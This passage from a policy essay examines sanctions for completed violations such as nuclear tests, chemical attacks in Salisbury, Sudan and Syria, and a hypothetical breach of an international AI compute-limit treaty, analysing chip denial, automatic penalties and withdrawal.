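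The waivers of 2001 probably weakened the message most, because the reasons for them had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A future violator could conclude that its penalty would last only until the sender needed its help. In the earlier numerical example, sanctions of 20 a year for ten years imposed a discounted loss of 130. If an onlooker expects them to end after three years, the loss falls to 54, and it is even smaller if the sender removes most of the penalty within months. A government that valued a weapon at 100 would then go ahead even if it was certain to be punished.

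India escaped its penalty, and in 2008 the United States persuaded the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let it buy nuclear fuel and reactors, although India still would not sign the Nonproliferation Treaty. American officials had other reasons, including India's good record of not selling nuclear technology and their wish for a partner against China. But a large, well-connected state could reasonably have seen India's example as encouraging.

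There was still a case for relief. If Pakistan's economy had collapsed, its government might have lost control of its nuclear weapons or been tempted to sell its nuclear knowledge, and either would have been worse than sending a weak message. A sender that punishes a completed violation usually still has to deal with a more dangerous target, so it may do better to start with a penalty it can maintain, such as a ban on arms sales, than to impose a broad one and then lift most of it.

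In the quarter century after 1998, only North Korea tested nuclear weapons. The sanctions may have made some government more cautious, but nobody has identified one, and other factors could explain the lack of tests. Few countries had a weapon ready to test, and most of those that could have built one had American protection or did not want one. By then a worldwide network of instruments could also detect quite small explosions.

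### The chemical weapons law of 1991

The Glenn Amendment specified how the penalties began but not how they could end, so Congress had to pass a new law each time it wanted relief. By contrast, the Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991 included a way to end sanctions. Congress passed it after Iraq had used poison gas on Iranian soldiers and on its own Kurdish citizens. A chemical attack is a clear example of a completed violation because nobody can undo the poisoning, even if the attacker promises not to do it again.

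The law applies once the president determines that a foreign government has used chemical or biological weapons in breach of international law, or has used lethal ones against its own people. In the first round of sanctions, the United States immediately ends most foreign aid, arms sales, military financing and government credit, and stops exports of sensitive goods and technology.

The target then has three months to avoid a second round of sanctions. The president must certify that the target has stopped using the weapons, that it has given reliable assurances about the future, and that it will accept on-site inspections or that some other reliable check exists. If he cannot, he must impose at least three more sanctions from a list of six, which includes opposing loans from development banks, banning American bank loans to the target's government, restricting trade further, downgrading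 diplomatic relations and ending its airline's landing rights.

The sanctions last at least a year. After that, the president must lift them if the target has given assurances, is not preparing to use the weapons again, accepts inspections or some other reliable check, and is making restitution to the victims. The president can waive them earlier for national security reasons, or if the target's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed.

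This combines most of the possible aims of a penalty for a completed act. The assurances and inspections concern future attacks, and restitution concerns the harm already done. The one-year minimum is closer to plain punishment, because the sanctions last that long even if the target apologizes and pays restitution on the first day. A fixed minimum would be hard to defend as a countermeasure, but most of these sanctions are retorsion, which is lawful without that justification.

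### Salisbury

On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. Both survived, as did a police officer who became seriously ill. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied any involvement.

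The quickest response was diplomatic. Britain, the United States and more than twenty other countries expelled a total of about 150 Russian officials, and Russia expelled a similar number in return. The expulsions cost little money, but they may have disrupted Russian spying, since many of the Russians expelled were suspected intelligence officers. The joint expulsions were also a stronger condemnation than Britain could have delivered alone.

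The American law worked much more slowly. The State Department made its determination in August 2018, five months after the attack. It waived some of the first round of sanctions, including the cuts to foreign aid and the limits on exports for space cooperation and aviation safety. In November it told Congress that Russia had not met the conditions, which should have triggered the second round. President Donald Trump did not impose it until August 2019.

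The second round of sanctions was narrow. American banks could no longer lend the Russian government foreign currencies or buy its foreign-currency bonds directly from the issuer, but they could still buy its ruble bonds. The United States would also oppose development bank loans to Russia and restrict exports of certain chemical and biological goods. The cost to Americans was very small, and Russia borrowed little abroad anyway.

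The law gave the president little discretion over whether to punish, but he was reluctant and missed its deadlines. Other governments could see that the United States had eventually imposed a penalty for an attack on an ally's soil, but that it had taken seventeen months to impose all of it.

The public record shows no change in Russia's behavior. In August 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and a German military laboratory found he had been poisoned with a Novichok agent. The United States applied the 1991 law to Russia again in March 2021. In May 2024 the State Department determined that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian soldiers.

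The penalties for Salisbury did not stop Russia from committing another violation. They were light, and the Russian government may have valued the attack on Skripal much more than a few bond sales. It is harder to say whether the penalties affected anyone else.

The attack did lead other states to tighten the rule. In November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to the treaty's list of chemicals subject to strict declaration and inspection. Russia, which had proposed some of the additions, joined the consensus. Its support is poor evidence that it means to comply, because a state can back a clearer rule in public and break it in secret. But the change made it harder for any later user to argue that the treaty did not properly cover these poisons.

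### Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In May 2025 the State Department announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and sanctions under the 1991 law took effect at the end of June. The sanctions restricted US exports and access to US government credit, with waivers for some aid and other transactions. Sudan denied the accusation and said it would investigate.

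The sanctions could impose little further loss. American exports to Sudan were worth only about $57 million in 2024, and the United States had already frozen the assets of the army's leader, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, in January 2025. An army fighting for survival seems unlikely to give up a useful weapon over that. The sanctions also could do little to constrain the army, because it obtained its weapons elsewhere.

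The announcement was also flawed as condemnation, because it did not say when or where the attacks had taken place. The New York Times had reported in January, citing American officials, that the army had used chlorine at least twice in remote areas, but international inspectors had published no findings for other governments to consult. The experiments on learning from punishment suggest that a government that distrusts the United States will learn little about chemical weapons from sanctions whose grounds it cannot check.

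Since 2013, the United States has punished Syria, North Korea, Russia and Sudan under this law. None of them was an American ally, but that may simply be because no ally has used chemical weapons in those years, so the record can't show that the United States would ignore an ally's use of them. Its conduct in the 1980s is less reassuring. It favored Iraq in the war with Iran, and in 1988 the Reagan administration opposed a bill that would have imposed heavy sanctions on Iraq for gassing the Kurds.

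### Syria loses its vote

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, can impose its own penalty. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and agreed to destroy its chemical weapons. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the organization's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, but Syria did not do so.

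In April 2021 the convention's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Syria lost its vote in the organization's two main bodies, could not stand for election to the Executive Council and could not hold office. The members had never before suspended a state's rights in this way. Syria remained bound by the convention and still had to admit inspectors.

The suspension took privileges from Syria but left every member, including Syria, bound by the ban on chemical weapons. It placed almost no burden on the other members, so they had little reason to lift it early. It also followed an investigation, so governments that distrusted the United States could judge by the findings rather than by an American accusation. But Syria's vote mattered very little to President Bashar al-Assad, who was fighting to stay in power, so the suspension condemned his government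 without depriving it of much.

The timing makes it hard to claim that the vote had any effect on Syrian attacks. Most known attacks took place before 2019, and by then Assad's forces had recaptured much of the country. The American, British and French missile strikes on Syrian chemical sites in April 2018 are a more plausible deterrent than a vote three years later. The new authorities invited the inspectors to return after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, so that change resulted from the war rather than the vote.

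### Whether later use means that the norm failed

According to the State Department, Russia used chemical weapons again after Salisbury, and Sudan has used them too. These violations do not prove that the penalties failed or that the norm is dying, just as a murder does not prove that the law against murder has no effect. To judge the effect, researchers would need to know how many governments had the means and a strong motive to use chemical weapons, how many of them refrained, and how many would have refrained without any prospect of punishment. They can make a rough count of the first two but can only guess at the third.

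Other evidence is mixed. Russia, Syria and Sudan all denied the accusations, which suggests that openly using poison gas would still have hurt them, but it is unclear whether they feared shame, sanctions or lost support at home. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members of the convention had declared. But states also had military reasons to give these weapons up, since gas is of limited use against soldiers with protective equipment.

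The evidence that the norm had failed would be much stronger if governments openly used chemical weapons and claimed a right to them, if armies resumed training with them, or if members left the convention to build stockpiles. Even a widely respected norm could hold for reasons other than punishment, so to show that punishment upheld this one, one would want evidence from inside a government, such as a minister rejecting a general's proposal for a chemical attack by pointing to what happened to Syria.

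### What a single case can establish

Records from one case can settle some questions about motives. Before announcing the sanctions, Carter told his advisers that the Soviets would not leave Afghanistan, so it is implausible that he imposed them because he expected a withdrawal. The record of that meeting also shows that he wanted to influence later Soviet conduct, and that his advisers cared about allies and voters. It cannot show how much each motive mattered, or whether Carter would have acted without any one of them.

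The Glenn Amendment required Clinton to impose sanctions after the 1998 tests, so his imposing them is not evidence of what he wanted, and the list of aims came after the law had already taken effect. The decisions to ease the sanctions are better evidence of his motives and those of Congress, because then they had a choice. Officials who call a penalty a message to the world show how much they value that message when the penalty starts to harm their own interests. When the sanctions threatened wheat growers with losses, the Senate voted unanimously to spare them.

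A single case can provide good evidence that deterrence failed, but hardly ever that it succeeded. Pakistan tested after seeing India punished, so the penalty did not deter it. If Pakistan had held back, historians would still have had to ask whether it feared the sanctions, accepted Clinton's offer of aid, or had never been ready to test. They would need internal records showing that its leaders were close to deciding to test and gave up the idea because of India's punishment.

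Andropov's remark about Poland is the closest to such a record in these cases, but it does not show what made him fear sanctions. Historians can read it only because the Soviet Union collapsed and parts of its archives were opened. If the governments that were watching made similar records about the chemical attacks in Syria, Salisbury and Sudan, those records are still secret.

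## Penalties for a completed breach of an AI agreement

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement seems to both limit how powerful an AI system a state may build and penalize states that exceed the limit. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and relies on reporting and consultation rather than sanctions.

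The United States and China have made some looser arrangements. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not an AI system, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes their joint statement as brief and non-binding. In May 2026 MLex reported that the two governments had agreed to set shared guardrails for the most powerful models. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

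Three accounts of AI arrangements between the US and China mention no penalty for breaking them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and open a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety rules. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

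Brookings argues that the AI dialogue with China should share information instead of trading concessions, and that red lines might follow once the two sides trust each other a little more. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that binding limits can weaken the states that honor them and help those that do not. A penalty is one possible answer, since it takes back part of what the violator gains.

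### What the drafts provide for

Researchers have drafted treaties that governments have not yet negotiated. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone can build it safely.

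Their draft restricts training runs, the computations that set a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). It bans runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers had used for some leading models by 2025, and requires approval for runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the agreement. If the Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions." The article describes these as ways to prevent dangerous activities or reprimand the violator, which leaves some room for condemnation. The article does not specify how heavy the sanctions should be or when they should end.

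Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. Under Article XII, they are a last resort, normally used after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. States may use them only to prevent the development or deployment of superintelligence, and must stop once the threat is gone. Bombing a data center after a completed violation, just to make the violator suffer, would therefore breach the draft.

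The draft would require each state to punish researchers who do forbidden work, with penalties severe enough to deter others. Its measures against states mostly aim to prevent future violations rather than punish past ones. Scher and colleagues also admit that their framework concentrates on preventing training. If a model that could do catastrophic harm already existed, governments would need more invasive measures to control its use as well.

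In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put even more weight on prevention. They expect powerful states to threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is complete, and they consider treaties without verification ineffective. If a project is completed but shifts little power, they expect other states to condemn it anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defend the strategy in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stressing that it works by preemption and does not depend on retaliation.

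### Why prevention may need a penalty behind it

Hendrycks and Khoja quote critics of this plan, who argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason not to pursue a project, because losing it to sabotage leaves the state about as well off as giving it up voluntarily. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still slow a rival, because it has to spend money protecting its data centers, and can steer it toward less dangerous methods.

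A penalty would fill some of the gap. Suppose a state can spend 10 on a forbidden project that would be worth 100 to it if completed. If sabotage is the only risk, the project is worth attempting unless rivals have at least a 90 percent chance of stopping it. If the state also expects a penalty of 50 for finishing, an 80 percent chance is enough to deter it. If it expects that penalty whether it finishes or fails, 40 percent is enough. The figures are invented, and neither proposal includes this calculation, but it suggests that penalties and sabotage work better together, and that states should punish failed attempts too.

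### A finished training run

A dozen states, including the United States and China, might sign an agreement like MIRI's, and one of them might then secretly complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, and copy the weights to several sites. If the model had a trillion weights of one byte each, a copy would take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. Inspectors could watch officials erase one copy but could not establish that no others existed. Even if every copy were erased, the engineers would remember which methods worked.

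Nobody can undo the run, the copying or the learning. The violator refuses to apologize, pay compensation or admit inspectors. But it still has decisions to make about what to do with the model:

| Possible next step | What the violator needs | What other states can do |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Some chips, and many more to serve many users | Limit the scale of use |
| Sell AI services abroad | Foreign customers | Ban imports of the services |
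| Sell or publish the weights | A buyer or an internet connection | Threaten a further penalty |
| Train a stronger model | Large clusters of chips | Deny it chips, or disrupt the run |
| Buy chips | Foreign suppliers | Stop sales and smuggling |

The draft's own figures show that senders can do a lot to prevent the next large training run by denying chips, but very little to prevent quiet use of the finished model. Sixteen H100s are few enough to escape monitoring, and their 1,280 gigabytes of memory could hold the whole terabyte model. They could serve only a few users at once, but those might be the government's weapons designers. According to Scher and colleagues, however, the same 16 chips need about a week for a training run of 10²² operations, so another run of 10²⁶ would take them roughly 190 years.

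Publishing the weights would be a second irreversible act, possibly worse than the first. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public. So the senders should not treat the breach as entirely over just because the training run has ended.

Article IV of the draft treaty forbids certain training runs, so a breach ends when the run does. The states imposing sanctions would have a stronger legal claim if the breach were continuing, but for that the treaty would also have to forbid keeping, copying and running the resulting model.

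### Whom a penalty could influence

Barber's three kinds of objective apply differently here than they did to Rhodesia. Because the violator is determined not to comply, the primary objective is limited to constraining it and discouraging another breach. A government that rejects every demand about its existing model may still consider the penalties for building another.

The secondary objective concerns the sender's own public, including AI companies that gave up profitable work to comply with the ban and would see a foreign rival selling what they could not. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI expects companies undercut by less cautious foreign firms to lobby their governments against joining. After a breach, firms inside the agreement would presumably lobby to leave it. An import ban on the violator's AI services would protect their market and might reduce their lobbying.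 It would do the sender little harm, except to users who wanted the better product, but other governments might reasonably suspect protectionism.

The third objective is to keep the other parties in the agreement. After the breach, each would have to decide whether to keep observing a ban that had left it behind the violator, without knowing whether the others would. A joint penalty gives them some evidence about one another, because a state secretly planning its own breach would be reluctant to help set the punishment for one. The evidence is imperfect, since such a state might join in to avoid suspicion.

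### Few states to deter

In the earlier example of the sender's condition, punishing a breach made each of five later breaches 4 percentage points less likely. Each later breach would cause a harm of 200, so the punishment had a benefit of 40 and a cost of 30.

Five possible breaches may be too many to assume for an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. If two other states could carry out a comparable run and the violator could do so once more, there would be three possible breaches. The benefit of the penalty would then fall to 24, and it would no longer be worth imposing.

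Even three may be an overestimate. If China committed the breach, the United States would be both the main state imposing sanctions and the state most able to copy the breach. China would be in the same position if the United States committed it. American sanctions on China would do little to deter the American government. They might even make an American breach easier to justify at home, if officials presented both as parts of a tough response.

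The benefit of punishing a violator could rise again if more states become capable of a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than a hundredth as many in five years. The draft restricts research to stop this trend. If the restrictions failed, states that cannot carry out a forbidden run today might remember how the first violator was treated once they can.

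The harm may also be far greater than 200. If each later breach would do 1,000 of harm, a penalty that lowers the probability of each of three breaches by just one percentage point has a benefit of 30. People who fear extinction would put the harm higher still. But nobody can estimate a one-point change, and a penalty might instead raise the probability by a point, for instance by convincing the violator that it needs a stronger model for protection. Huge stakes increase both the possible benefit and the possible harm of a penalty, so they do not by themselves favor punishment.

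The violator is probably the state most likely to commit the next breach, because it has shown both the ability and the will. This gives the senders a reason to hold some sanctions back. If they could impose losses of 130 in total and imposed all of them after the first run, the violator would have nothing further to lose from a second. Imposing 80 and keeping 50 in reserve would let them punish a second run or the release of the weights. A lighter first penalty deters other states less, but that matters less when there are so few of them.

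### Three versions of the breach

Whether the sender's condition holds depends on what the model turns out to do and who built it. All the numbers below, and those in the starting case above, are invented.

| Version | Later breaches | Fall in probability of each | Harm of each | Benefit | Cost of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 4 points | 200 | 24 | 30 |
| The breach changes little, and the penalty is light | 3 | 2 points | 200 | 12 | 5 |
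| The violator gains a lasting lead | 3 | 0.5 points | 1,000 | 15 | 30 |
| The violator supplies inputs that the senders need | 3 | 4 points | 200 | 24 | 70 |

A breach is easiest to punish when the resulting model is hardly better than those already in use, although the senders will be tempted to let the matter go. The violator has gained little that it could use to retaliate, and a light penalty may outweigh its gain. The parties would also find out whether they can act together, at a time when a mistake would do limited harm. In the table, a penalty costing 5 is worth imposing if it lowers each probability by slightly less than one point. However, few states would be tempted to copy a breach that produced a disappointing model, so the probabilities may already be too low for a penalty to reduce them much.

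A lasting lead makes deterrence much harder. The violator could use the model to find substitutes for imports, design better chips or attack the senders' computer networks. If it halved its losses each year, ten years of sanctions starting at 20 a year would produce a discounted loss of about 36 instead of 130. A state that saw the violator grow rich and powerful would hardly be deterred by a loss of that size. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could dominate its rivals completely, in which case nobody could punish it.

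Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, to whom Hendrycks and Khoja respond, doubt that one state could get so far ahead, since American and Chinese AI have been only months apart. But the gap was that small while both countries were racing. Under a ban, the other states' restraint would help preserve the violator's lead. If methods kept improving by a factor of three each year, permitted training runs would match the forbidden one after a little more than four years, or later if the research restrictions worked. Even with sanctions, the remaining parties would have to choose between tolerating the lead and abandoning the agreement.

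Constraint could still justify some measures. Suppose that denying the violator chips costs the senders 10 units and delays its next large training run by a year, and that they value a year to prepare at 25. The measure is then worth taking even if it deters nobody. But the senders have to act before the violator has stocked up on chips or learned to make its own.

The third version fits China fairly well. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the Lowy Institute lists China's restrictions on critical mineral exports among Washington's chief concerns. In November 2026, China's rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated the previous year, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. If Beijing answered a penalty with further cuts that harmed the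 senders by 40, their total cost would rise from 30 to 70.

Senders who accepted such a loss would give onlookers strong evidence of their commitment. But the penalty would have to lower each probability by nearly 12 points to justify the loss. A narrower penalty might do better. If it had half the deterrent effect but caused a loss of only 10 and provoked no retaliation, its benefit of 12 would just exceed the loss. Stockpiles and alternative suppliers would also help, as long as the senders arranged them before the breach.

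The same problem would arise if the United States were the violator, since American companies design most AI chips and many countries rely on American software and banks. Its allies might find it harder to impose a penalty than China would.

### Disputes about what happened

The proposals contain much more about detecting and stopping forbidden projects than about punishing finished ones, so most replies to the objections below are inferences from the proposals.

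A government could deny that the run took place or blame a company. Blaming a company would not help it much under MIRI's draft, because each state promises not to permit forbidden runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. Denial is harder to deal with, because nobody can tell from a model's abilities exactly how much computation went into it, and the violator could claim that a more efficient method kept it within the limit. But the draft allows only approved methods in runs above 10²² operations, and Scher and colleagues would take a novel method as evidence of forbidden research, so the violator would often be admitting to a different breach.

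Inspectors might establish the facts if they had access. Article X requires access within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, but the Executive Council must make that decision by consensus. An accused council member could apparently block both the inspection and a finding that it had broken the agreement. Other states could still impose their own trade restrictions, but they would have less evidence to justify them.

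Mistaken punishment would harm an innocent state and weaken the agreement. In the earlier example, an 80 percent chance of losing 130, an expected loss of 104, was just enough to deter a state with 100 to gain. If a complying state also faced a 10 percent chance of being punished by mistake, breaking the rule would raise its expected loss by only 91, which is less than the 100 it would gain. A panel that published its evidence and doubts would reduce this danger.

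Identifying the saboteur matters less in Hendrycks and Khoja's account, because the fear of sabotage may deter a state even if nobody knows who carried it out. A penalty meant to support a rule has to be more open, because onlookers need to know what the target did and who objected.

### A price, and an advertisement

A wealthy government might treat a fixed penalty as the price of a training run, much as parents at daycare centers in Haifa came to treat the fine for picking up their children late. For most rules this would be tolerable if the price covered the harm, but it is a poor arrangement for an act that might cause a catastrophe, because nobody could compensate the victims.

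Besides stating that payment does not make the model lawful, the agreement could base the penalty on how the violator uses the model after the breach. A state that sold access to the model would lose more each year than one that kept it switched off. This would work better against commercial gains than military ones, because the senders could observe sales fairly well but could hardly observe private use.

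Punishing the breach also draws attention to what the violator gained, which could trigger Carnegie and Carson's threat mechanism. A demonstration of a powerful model might tempt even previously uninterested governments. If the violator had already put the model on sale, the senders would reveal little by responding. If the violator was keeping the model secret, the senders could announce that it had exceeded the limit without describing the model's abilities or how engineers built it.

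If only two or three states were capable, the sanctioning governments might not need to announce anything. They could show those states the evidence privately and tell them what the penalty would be. But they would give up the public condemnation and the domestic benefits, and the penalty would be hard to keep secret because suppliers, banks and several legislatures would have to help enforce it.

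### A violator that leaves

One of R Street's historical warnings is that a state can formally leave a treaty and then build what the treaty had forbidden. MIRI's draft is meant to discourage this by requiring a departing state to give twelve months' notice, cooperate with inspectors, and remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, the state remains subject to Protective Actions if it works toward superintelligence.

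A state that has already broken the central rule is unlikely to hand over its data centers when it leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, withdrawal does not cancel obligations that arose from an earlier breach. The practical defense is to choose penalties that do not depend on membership. Restrictions on chip sales would still affect a state that has left, because it has to buy chips from someone, while the loss of a council seat would not.

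### Automatic penalties

In an automatic scheme, the penalty begins once a body establishes a breach, with no further vote. Like the Glenn Amendment, the scheme would commit the senders in advance. It would also take away the weeks the violator could otherwise use to offer each sender a separate deal.

MIRI's consensus rule would have to change for this to work against China or the United States. One model is the World Trade Organization, where a dispute panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. An accused state cannot stop a ruling on its own, but a powerful member can still disable the system. The United States refused for years to approve new judges for the organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019. Losing parties have therefore been able to keep rulings from taking effect by appealing them. Under MIRI's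 draft, the Executive Council would appoint the head of the technical body, so either founding member could similarly obstruct that body by refusing to approve a head.

An automatic penalty also cannot adapt to the three versions of the breach. The senders might be able to bear a broad embargo after a minor violation, but the same embargo could ruin them if the violator controls essential minerals. It would be safer to make a modest penalty automatic and let the senders decide on the rest, although onlookers would then have to guess what the larger part of the penalty would be.

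### Suspending benefits or denying chips

Suspension works best if membership is worth something. In its post, MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and giving poorer members technical help. The other members could withdraw these benefits from a violator with almost no harm to themselves and keep observing the ban, as members of the chemical weapons inspectorate did when they took away Syria's vote. Suspension could seriously hurt a middle-sized state that relied on the shared clusters, but it would barely affect the United States and China, which are the two most likely violators and would provide most of the benefits.

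Withholding chips is more promising, because the violator needs them for its next training run and to sell services on a large scale. The supply chain also depends on unusually few companies. According to MIRI, American companies design most of the chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest features. Existing chips wear out or become obsolete. A violator that lost a tenth of its stock each year and could not replace any of it would have about 59 percent left after five years.

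That is slow if the danger comes within the next twelve months, and the violator would spend the time trying to build its own supply chain. China is already trying to do this, though MIRI considers its progress slow. The United States would probably be even harder to cut off for long, despite its dependence on foreign factories.

The United States has also already imposed part of this penalty. In November 2026 it began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep Chinese companies from using them in overseas data centers, HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends using export controls to put maximum pressure on Beijing to change its position on AI safety. But a state that cannot buy the best chips while it obeys the rules has less to lose by breaking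 them. To make chip denial a penalty for a breach, the United States would first have to sell China more chips in return for compliance, which American supporters of export controls would surely resist.

Scher and colleagues mention a way to combine denial with an automatic penalty. Manufacturers could build locks into new AI chips so that the chips stop working without regular approval from several parties. If a state left the agreement, the others could withhold approval and disable chips it already owned. They could do the same after a finding that a state had completed a forbidden run.

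Locking the chips by withholding approval to run them would act much faster than waiting for them to wear out, and it would not require the violator's consent at the time. But the violator would still have the model weights, and might run them on older chips or find a way around the locks. States would also hesitate to let rivals shut down their data centers, since a rival might do so in a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan. They would have more reason to accept the locks if the other parties could withhold approval only after an independent technical finding, and if those parties' own chips would stop working under the same conditions.
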